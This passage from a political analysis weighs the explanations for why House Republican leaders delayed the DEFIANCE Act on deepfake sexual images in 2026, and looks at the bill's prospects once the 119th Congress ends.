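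- She did not identify who had said it, and she was repeating what her staff had told her.

She also said this had happened "under both party leaderships." That makes the practice more plausible in general but is hard to reconcile with the theory about 2028, because Democratic leaders would not have blocked her bills to help Republicans win a presidential election. Her own theory was broader. She said the political establishment wanted to portray "an ascendant and popular movement as ineffective." If she is right, the leaders' reluctance may predate her presidential prospects.

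Her account may not be independent of Politico's. In mid-July she had told people to ask Jim Jordan about the delay, but she is not reported to have suggested a motive until after the Politico story. Politico's four sources could also include members of her staff. Later coverage did not add new witnesses. Raw Story's *AOC floats wild theory why Mike Johnson is stonewalling 'deepfakes' bill* (2026) repeated her remarks from the show and referred to the earlier report.

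Republican leaders Johnson and Jordan praised the bill, raised no objection to its contents and never scheduled it. That fits the explanation, but leaders who cared little about the bill would have behaved the same way.

A better test is whether House leaders looked for a way to pass the policy without giving Ocasio-Cortez the credit. They had one in S. 1837, which is Dick Durbin's bill and had Lindsey Graham as its lead Republican. After Graham died in July, Johnson could have presented a House vote as a tribute to him. He did not, which suggests either that Ocasio-Cortez's name was not the obstacle or that he expected her to get the credit anyway. The second possibility is reasonable, since Garcia called the Senate's passage of the bill a sign of her growing influence in January, and Wheeler called it an "AOC-led bill" in a conservative outlet in July.

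Almost half of H.R. 3562's cosponsors in February were Republicans, which counts against a stronger claim that the whole party wanted to deny her a success. But the original claim is only about Republican leaders, who decide what reaches the floor and have more responsibility for the party's prospects in national elections.

Blocking the bill was also a poor way to limit her appeal, though the leaders may still have done it for that reason. If Johnson had quietly scheduled a vote in March, few voters would have noticed. Because he didn't, she could accuse Republicans on a talk show of allowing "pedophiles and sexual abusers to run amok." It is also unclear whether the bill would help her win a Democratic primary, since Axios reported that some critics on the left already considered her too pragmatic.

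Neither Johnson nor Jordan is known to have denied Politico's claim. This slightly supports the claim, because a denial would have been easy, but politicians often ignore anonymous accusations. Johnson's July remarks also came two days before the story appeared, and Fox News (2026) reported no reply from Jordan's office to a request for comment made in mid-July, before the story.

The House had still not voted by December 2, weeks after the November election. If the leaders had only wanted to avoid giving a prominent Democrat a success before the midterms, they could have held the vote afterwards. A concern about 2028 would have given them a reason to keep delaying.

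Johnson met Paris Hilton in his office on November 17. TMZ's *Paris Hilton Meets with House Speaker Mike Johnson* (2026) reported that they discussed the DEFIANCE Act and that Hilton thought the meeting went very well. The meeting is some evidence that Johnson had not firmly decided to kill the bill, since he would have had little reason to invite more publicity if he had. It also gave him a chance to pass the bill and share the credit with Hilton. He is not known to have promised a vote.

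### Lack of floor time

No House leader is known to have blamed the delay on a shortage of floor time. The House did have a chaotic summer, though, mainly because of the SAVE America Act, which would require people to prove their citizenship when they register to vote and show identification when they vote. In late June, Johnson tried and failed to attach it to the annual defense bill. He then sent members home for the July 4 recess two days early, according to Rep. McClellan's office (2026), a Democratic source.

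A group of Republicans blocked most House floor business until July 14. One of them, Anna Paulina Luna, made her vote conditional on attaching the SAVE America Act to must-pass legislation. Luna also cosponsors H.R. 3562, the House version of the DEFIANCE Act, so at least one member of the group supported the bill.

The trouble continued after the floor reopened. *House GOP leadership pulls VA bill amid House floor turmoil* (Green, 2026) reported that Johnson withdrew a veterans bill on July 16 after rebels tried to block cuts to disability compensation for tinnitus and sleep apnea. On July 21, Duball (2026) counted only 33 working days left in the year when both chambers were due to meet, which gave Johnson reason to be selective about the bills he brought to the floor.

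But the blockade lasted about two of the 46 weeks that S. 1837 had spent in the House by December 2. The bill arrived more than five months before the blockade began, so Johnson could have scheduled it in the winter or spring. If floor time had been the problem, other popular bills would have had to wait too.

The House moved quickly on at least one other bill. In June, it passed the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act by 358 to 32, one day after the Senate passed it by 85 to 5, as The New Republic reported. That was a major bill, whereas the DEFIANCE Act needs only 40 minutes of debate under suspension of the rules. On July 22, eight days after the blockade ended, the House passed the defense bill and prepared to take up a budget bill that included money for the Iran war and farm aid, according to NOTUS's *Stock Block* (2026). A full count of the bills passed under suspension in June and July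 would be a more precise test, but these examples show that the House could act when its leaders wanted it to.

The blockade may not have prevented a vote on the DEFIANCE Act. A small group in the majority usually blocks floor business by refusing to support special rules, but the House can consider a bill under suspension of the rules without one. If the rebels did this, a bill with broad Democratic support was among the few things Johnson could still have passed. He also had two spare days in late June, when he sent members home early.

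The day after the House vote on the housing bill, Donald Trump announced that he would not sign it until Congress passed the SAVE America Act. House leaders might then have seen less point in sending him another bipartisan bill, such as the DEFIANCE Act. This is a guess, though, and it cannot explain the delay before June.

The leaders' attention was probably scarcer than floor time. Johnson spent much of the summer bargaining with members of his own party, and the DEFIANCE Act had no deadline until the end of the year. It also had no advocate he badly needed to please, like Melania Trump in 2025. Wheeler's report that Johnson was unsure in July where the bill stood in committee fits this explanation well.

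Neglect is therefore the main alternative to the claim about Ocasio-Cortez, although it is an inference from the leaders' behavior and nobody involved has offered it publicly. It explains the delay in the spring better than the delay in the autumn, because reporters asked Johnson about the bill in July and Hilton discussed it with him in November. He may still have considered the bill unimportant after that, but he could hardly have forgotten it.

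### Doubts about the bill itself

No House member, industry group or civil liberties group is known to have publicly opposed the DEFIANCE Act in 2026. The only critic Semblen lists is Senator Cynthia Lummis, who objected to the earlier version in 2024 but did not block the bill in January 2026.

Groups that often worry about restrictions on speech or technology supported it:

- **The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation** issued its statement on the day the Senate passed S. 1837. It argued that the bill would not discourage lawful speech. This is the more useful endorsement for judging the current text.
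- **The Center for Democracy & Technology** endorsed the 2024 version in June of that year. Its endorsement may not have taken account of the heavier damages in the text that the Senate passed that July.
- **Fight for the Future** campaigns against online censorship. On its campaign page, Fight for the Future calls the bill a model for AI legislation and credits its "specificity" with keeping online speech safe.

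If doubts about the text had caused the delay, Jordan could have asked the sponsors for changes or held a markup to amend the bill. He would also have had good reason to tell reporters about his doubts, since careful drafting is a more respectable explanation than denying a rival credit. Instead, he called the bill "very important."

There are two hints that someone had concerns in private. Ocasio-Cortez and Lee said in January that they had dealt with objections to the earlier version, and Jordan's talks with Lee in July may have been about the wording. But neither Jordan nor Lee is reported to have mentioned a provision that needed to change.

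A conservative chairman might dislike the fixed damages or object to federal lawsuits over images that the maker never shared. No House Republican is known to have made either argument about this bill, but members with such doubts would have good reason to keep quiet, because opposing a bill for victims of sexual abuse is unpopular. The objection to fixed damages would also apply to the 2022 law on real intimate images, in which Congress accepted fixed damages of $150,000.

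### Musk and the technology industry

There is no public evidence that Elon Musk or his company xAI asked House leaders to delay the bill. His influence is still an obvious suspicion, because xAI's chatbot produced the images that prompted the Senate to act and, as Garcia noted in January, he had resumed supporting Republicans.

xAI did have a reason to want the bill to fail. It was already fighting lawsuits over Grok's images, and it is uncertain whether S. 1837 would let victims sue an AI company whose model generates a deepfake at a user's request. A company in that position might prefer that Congress not create a clearer federal claim with fixed damages.

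However, the bill was easier to stop in the Senate, where a single senator could have blocked it on January 13 by objecting. None did, even though the outcry over Grok was then at its height. In the House, xAI would have had to persuade the Speaker or rely on a committee chairman to hold back the companion bill. The House had also let the first DEFIANCE Act expire without a vote in January 2025, almost a year before the Grok images appeared, so it did not need pressure from xAI to do this.

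The rest of the industry seems even less likely to have caused the delay. OpenAI endorsed the bill on June 24, according to ThreatCluster's *Mlex OpenAI Backs US Defiance Act Against Nonconsensual Deepfakes* (2026). If House leaders had been waiting for reassurance from AI companies, the endorsement should have helped, but a month later Jordan said that no committee action was planned.

Some Republicans may have misunderstood whom the bill targets. Fox News titled a video about it "Bipartisan push to sue AI companies over deepfake images," while the Riverfront Times reported that only the people who make and distribute deepfakes would be liable. Steakin thought the bill would help Ocasio-Cortez present herself as "the tough-on-Big-Tech Democrat," although it contains nothing specific to technology companies. A leader who believed the Fox headline might have worried about the industry even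 without hearing from it. But Lee, who had said in January that the bill did not create a claim against tech companies, could easily have corrected him.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and wider AI legislation

House leaders may have thought the TAKE IT DOWN Act had already dealt with the problem. Its removal rule took effect only in May 2026, so a member could have argued for waiting to see how well it worked. But no House leader is known to have made this argument. In July, Johnson said he supported the DEFIANCE Act, and Jordan called it important.

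It would also have been a weak argument, because the 2025 law does not give victims a clear right to sue. But that law may still have made a second bill less politically urgent. Republicans could tell voters that they had acted against deepfakes, and the credit for it went to the first lady and two Republican sponsors. Passing the DEFIANCE Act would have added little to that record and would have given a Democrat some of the credit. This is conjecture too, but it would help explain why leaders who had been eager to pass the first bill were slow with the second.

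Two larger packages were under discussion in 2026, but neither gives much support to the idea that leaders were saving the bill for one.

The first was a House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had led the chamber's bipartisan AI task force with Republican Jay Obernolte. In May, Lieu's office reprinted CNBC's report on the bill as *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026). Lieu said the bill was "not designed to be controversial" and drew on bipartisan bills that other members had introduced. The DEFIANCE Act fits that description. But Lieu was in the minority and could not schedule a vote, so his plans are little evidence of what Johnson or Jordan intended.

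The second was an AI package that Republican senators were trying to advance. Trump reportedly met with Ted Cruz, Marsha Blackburn and other senators on July 20 to discuss it, according to Duball. The most prominent part of the package was the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a long-debated bill to protect minors online. When reporters asked Johnson about the DEFIANCE Act the next day, he was unsure of its status. If he had planned to add it to this package, saying so would have been a better answer.

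The defense bill was an even less suitable vehicle. Only six Democrats voted for it on July 22, partly because Republicans had attached the SAVE America Act. Adding the DEFIANCE Act would have forced that act's Democratic supporters either to vote against their own bill or to vote for election rules that most of them rejected.

Putting the bill in a package would also have made little sense if the aim was to pass it. S. 1837 had no public opponents in the House and could have gone straight to the president. Joining it to disputed legislation would have given members new reasons to vote against it. Leaders do sometimes hold back a popular bill to attract votes for a package, but there is no sign that they saw the DEFIANCE Act this way.

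### How the explanations rank

The ranking below lists neglect separately from a lack of floor time, because the House had time for the bill even when its leaders were busy.

| Explanation | Who has offered it | Strength of evidence | Part of the delay it could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Denying Ocasio-Cortez a success | Four unnamed people working on the bill; Ocasio-Cortez | Moderate | All of it |
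| 2. Neglect by busy leaders | Nobody publicly; inferred from their conduct | Weak to moderate | Mainly January to July |
| 3. Lack of floor time | No House leader | Strong for the blockade, weak otherwise | Late June to mid-July |
| 4. Doubts about the text | No House member in 2026 | Weak | Possibly all of it, if the doubts were private |
| 5. The TAKE IT DOWN Act or a wider package | No House leader | Conjecture | Mainly May onward |
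| 6. Musk or the technology industry | Hinted at in press coverage | Conjecture | Possibly all of it |

The first explanation probably accounts for at least part of the delay. People close to the bill offered it, no leader is known to have denied it, and the leaders gave no competing reason when reporters asked. The evidence would be much stronger if a Republican leader or aide confirmed it on the record, or if someone described a conversation in which Johnson or Jordan gave this reason.

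This explanation is also compatible with most of the others. Johnson may have neglected the bill in the spring, lost a few weeks to the blockade in the summer, and then seen no reason to hurry for Ocasio-Cortez's benefit as talk of her candidacy grew. He would not have needed to decide in January to block it. Doubts about the text fit less well, because the people working on the bill told Politico that it faced no other obstacle.

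## What happens to the bill when this Congress ends

S. 1837 and H.R. 3562 expire at noon on January 3, 2027, when the 119th Congress ends. The Senate's approval of S. 1837 expires too, so supporters would have to get a new bill through both chambers. Passage should be easier in the House next year because Democrats won a majority in November, but it may be harder in the Senate because neither of the bill's lead sponsors will be there.

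### The deadline

The date comes from the Constitution, which ends every House member's term at that hour. *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026), from the activist site YAC News, gives the same date and says that the right to sue that the bill would create "lapses with it." Victims would keep the rights they have now, because the 2022 right to sue over real intimate images and the TAKE IT DOWN Act would both stay in force.

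In practice, the House has to act before its members go home for Christmas. Suspension of the rules is the easiest route. After December 2, the days left for it are December 7–9 and, if the House is still meeting, December 14–16. Leaders can add or cancel days, and they may keep members in Washington if Congress has not agreed on government funding.

The House would also have time to pass S. 1837 by unanimous consent or under a special rule. There might be just enough time for a Judiciary Committee vote on H.R. 3562, but the Senate would then have to pass that bill as well. A discharge petition is almost certainly too late. If 218 members signed one on December 7 and the House met every weekday, the seven-day wait would last until December 16. The vote would come a day or more later, and only if more than six days remained in the session.

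### The defense and funding bills

Congress usually passes the annual defense bill in December, and Donald Trump signed the last one on December 18, 2025. This year's House version is H.R. 8800, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources*. The House passed it in July by 216 to 212, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). The two chambers still have to agree on a final text.

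Dick Durbin tried to attach the DEFIANCE Act to the annual defense bill in 2024. Speaker Mike Johnson could support adding it this time, since he was willing to attach the Republican elections bill, as Bullis and Green reported in *Johnson unveils plan to tie SAVE America Act to annual defense bill* (2026). But if the elections bill stays in the final text, most Democrats will probably vote against the whole package.

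The other candidate is a funding measure. Current funding runs out on December 11, under a stopgap that the House passed on September 1 (ABC News, *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections*, 2026). If Congress misses the date, the government will have its third partial shutdown of the year. Trapnell (2026) reported on November 30 in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another stopgap, lasting into February or March, was the most likely outcome.

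A short stopgap is a poor bill to attach the DEFIANCE Act to. Stopgaps are meant to continue existing spending with few changes, and negotiators have an incentive to refuse extra items because accepting one encourages requests for others. They do make exceptions. The White House wants money for missile defense and fighting wildfires, among other things, and four senators in the Democratic caucus want limits on spending for the Iran war. The DEFIANCE Act costs little and has support in both parties, so it would be easier to grant than either of these requests, but somebody with influence over the negotiations would have to ask for it.

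Nobody appears to have publicly proposed adding the DEFIANCE Act to either bill this December. Members file hundreds of amendments to the defense bill, so a member may have tried to add the act without attracting attention. In November, Paris Hilton and the act's sponsors campaigned for a separate House vote.

The expected stopgap would also create an opportunity next year. If it expires in February or March, Congress will need another funding bill within weeks of the new House taking office. House Democrats will have much more influence over that bill than over the stopgap.

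### The new House majority

Democrats will control the House for the first time in four years (CBS News, *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years*). They nominated Hakeem Jeffries for Speaker on November 18 (Williams 2026, *Democrats nominate Hakeem Jeffries for House speaker, setting stage for historic first*). The full House chooses the Speaker when it convenes on January 3 (Boggs 2026, *Hakeem Jeffries poised to become first Black speaker of the House*). Jeffries should win if nearly all Democrats vote for him.

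Jim Jordan will lose the chairmanship of the Judiciary Committee. Jamie Raskin is the likeliest successor, because a party that wins a majority usually promotes its senior member on a committee to chairman. The U.S. Congress record lists Raskin as a cosponsor of H.R. 3562, so he would have little reason to hold the bill back, though an early markup isn't guaranteed.

Jeffries's position is less clear. The same record, from February 2026, does not list him as a cosponsor, though party leaders often leave cosponsorship to other members. After the election he said that Democrats would focus on everyday costs and look for common ground with Republicans (Boggs and St. George, 2026, *Jeffries claims mandate to address affordability after Democratic Party win*). According to a Roll Call headline on November 17, he had also put an immigration bill high on the party's list. The DEFIANCE Act would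 fit his promise to look for common ground, and it needs too little floor time to compete with these priorities.

Democratic leaders would also have no partisan reason to deny Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez a success. They might have other reasons, since other Democrats may run for president in 2028, and she said in July that leaders of both parties had held back her bills. Still, it would be awkward for Jeffries to stall the bill after his party had spent a year accusing Republicans of doing so.

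The change of majority also makes a special rule more useful, because Democrats under Jeffries could adopt the rule and pass the bill without any Republican votes if they stayed united.

Republican cosponsors Nancy Mace and Brian Fitzpatrick will not be in the next House, but the bill has gained at least one Republican advocate. Kat Cammack of Florida, who chairs the Republican Women's Caucus, hosted an event with Hilton on November 17 to rally support for it, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. She was not on the February list of cosponsors.

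### What supporters would have to do again

The sponsors can reuse every word of S. 1837, but they have to repeat each formal step:

1. **Introduction.** A member of each chamber introduces the bill, which gets a new number. The list of cosponsors starts again from zero.
2. **Committee.** Each chamber normally refers its version to its Judiciary Committee. Either chamber can skip a committee vote, as the Senate did in January 2026.
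3. **Passage.** Both chambers pass the same text. Either one can go first.
4. **Signature.** The president signs the bill, or Congress overrides a veto with two thirds of each chamber.

Any discharge petition would also have to start again, after a new 30-day wait in committee.

The sponsors could use a new bill to correct weaknesses in S. 1837, such as by specifying whether a victim can collect the fixed damages from each defendant or when a company that makes image software is liable. The first change would be fairly safe, but with the second they might lose the support of OpenAI and other groups that like the bill's focus on individuals. If they mainly want speed, they should probably keep the current text, because the Senate has already passed it once.

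### The Senate without Graham and Durbin

Neither senator who led the bill will be in the next Congress. Lindsey Graham died in July, and Durbin, who did not run for another term, leaves in January.

It is unclear who will replace them. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is an obvious candidate because he helped introduce the 2024 version, publicly pressed the House to pass it and has a term that runs until 2031. Amy Klobuchar, who also helped introduce it, is a less certain choice because she entered the race for governor of Minnesota in January 2026. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who worked with Durbin on the 2024 substitute, could also help.

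Losing the sponsors matters most if a senator objects. Almost any senator could make the brief request for unanimous consent, but someone first has to find out which colleagues have doubts and persuade them. Durbin did this, or something like it, between Cynthia Lummis's objection in June 2024 and the bill's passage six weeks later. His successor will have less experience with the bill and may have less influence.

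The Senate will also have new members whose views on the bill are unknown. Semblen lists 121 people across both chambers who were elected to the next Congress and are not serving in this one, and it records no position on the bill for any of them. Most are joining the House, where a few opponents would not matter. In the Senate, one new member who dislikes the fixed damages, or doesn't want to help Ocasio-Cortez before 2028, could block a quick vote.

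On the other hand, Lummis, the only senator known to have objected to the bill, is leaving too. She announced in December 2025 that she would not seek re-election. Most of the senators who let the bill pass in January 2026 will still be in the Senate, and they would find it hard to explain opposing the same text later.

If a senator objected, the Senate could still pass the bill, but leaders would need several days of floor time and 60 votes to end debate. The votes would probably be easier to get than the time. Supporters could also try to attach the bill to a larger one, and the funding measure due in February or March would be the first good opportunity.

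The House could reduce the need for a strong Senate sponsor by passing the bill first. In both previous attempts, the Senate passed the bill and then waited for the House. If a House led by Jeffries passed a new version early in 2027, senators would receive a bill that the House had already approved by recorded vote. If many House Republicans voted for it, senators would be less likely to object.

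### Whether Trump would sign it

It is also unclear where Trump stands on the DEFIANCE Act. The best reason to expect him to sign it is that he backed and signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which allows prison sentences for publishing deepfakes. He has no obvious reason to support those penalties but oppose lawsuits.

There are two reasons for doubt. The public associates this bill with Ocasio-Cortez, while the first lady championed the other. His stand on the housing bill in June also suggests he is willing to hold up one popular measure to get another.

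A refusal to sign would matter more in late December than it did in June. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or send it back. If he does neither while Congress is in session, the bill becomes law anyway. If Congress has adjourned for good and he cannot send it back, the bill dies by pocket veto, which members cannot override.

The president's ten days to act on a bill start when it reaches the White House, which can be well after the final vote. If S. 1837 arrived by December 22, the ten days would end before this Congress does. If it arrived later, or if Congress adjourned for good before the ten days ended, Trump could keep the bill from becoming law by not signing it.

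The House has to pass S. 1837 before this Congress ends, but Trump could sign it a few days later. Joe Biden signed the Social Security Fairness Act on January 5, 2025, two days after the Congress that passed it expired.

### When the bill could become law

The dates below are the earliest that seem plausible, not predictions.

| Case | Earliest enactment | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The House passes S. 1837 in December | The week of December 7, 2026 | Johnson schedules a suspension vote, the House changes nothing and Trump signs within days |
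| Congress adds the text to the stopgap | About December 11, 2026 | Negotiators accept it within a week and both chambers meet the funding deadline |
| Congress adds the text to the defense bill | Mid to late December 2026 | Negotiators accept it and the final bill can pass both chambers |
| Sponsors reintroduce the bill in January | May 2027 | It moves as fast as the TAKE IT DOWN Act did in 2025, and Trump signs it |

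**A December vote** would be the easiest outcome to arrange but still looks unlikely, with perhaps a one in ten chance. Johnson has had the bill since January and has not brought it up on any of the available days. But the election has weakened the main political reason for waiting. If he and his colleagues wanted to deny Ocasio-Cortez a success, holding the bill until January would no longer work, because a Democratic House could then pass a version with her name on it, closer to the 2028 primaries. If the House passed S. 1837 now, Johnson could claim some of the credit. He may not see it that way, or he may have too much else to do before December 11.

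**Attachment to another bill** is even less likely. More people would have to agree to it than to a separate vote, and there is no sign that anyone is working on it. It would become more attractive if the House ran out of time for small bills but had to stay in session to finish the defense bill.

**Reintroduction** is the most likely case and has the least certain date. Congress can move faster than the table suggests. Trump signed the Laken Riley Act on January 29, 2025, less than four weeks after that Congress began. But the DEFIANCE Act will not be what that bill was, an early priority for a party that controlled both chambers and the White House.

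Passage could also take much longer. The Senate took almost six months to pass the first DEFIANCE Act and nearly eight to pass the second. At that pace, a bill introduced in January 2027 would pass the Senate between July and September, and a willing House could send it to Trump by early autumn. If the House goes first and no senator objects, the bill could realistically reach him in the spring. At a guess, it has a slightly better than even chance of becoming law by the end of 2027. The main risks are Trump and a possible objection in the Senate.

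Even if the new bill passed easily, it would probably not cover deepfakes that people made and posted during the delay. The sponsors could not easily fix this by making the bill retroactive, because defendants would challenge a $150,000 penalty for conduct that the law did not clearly cover at the time.
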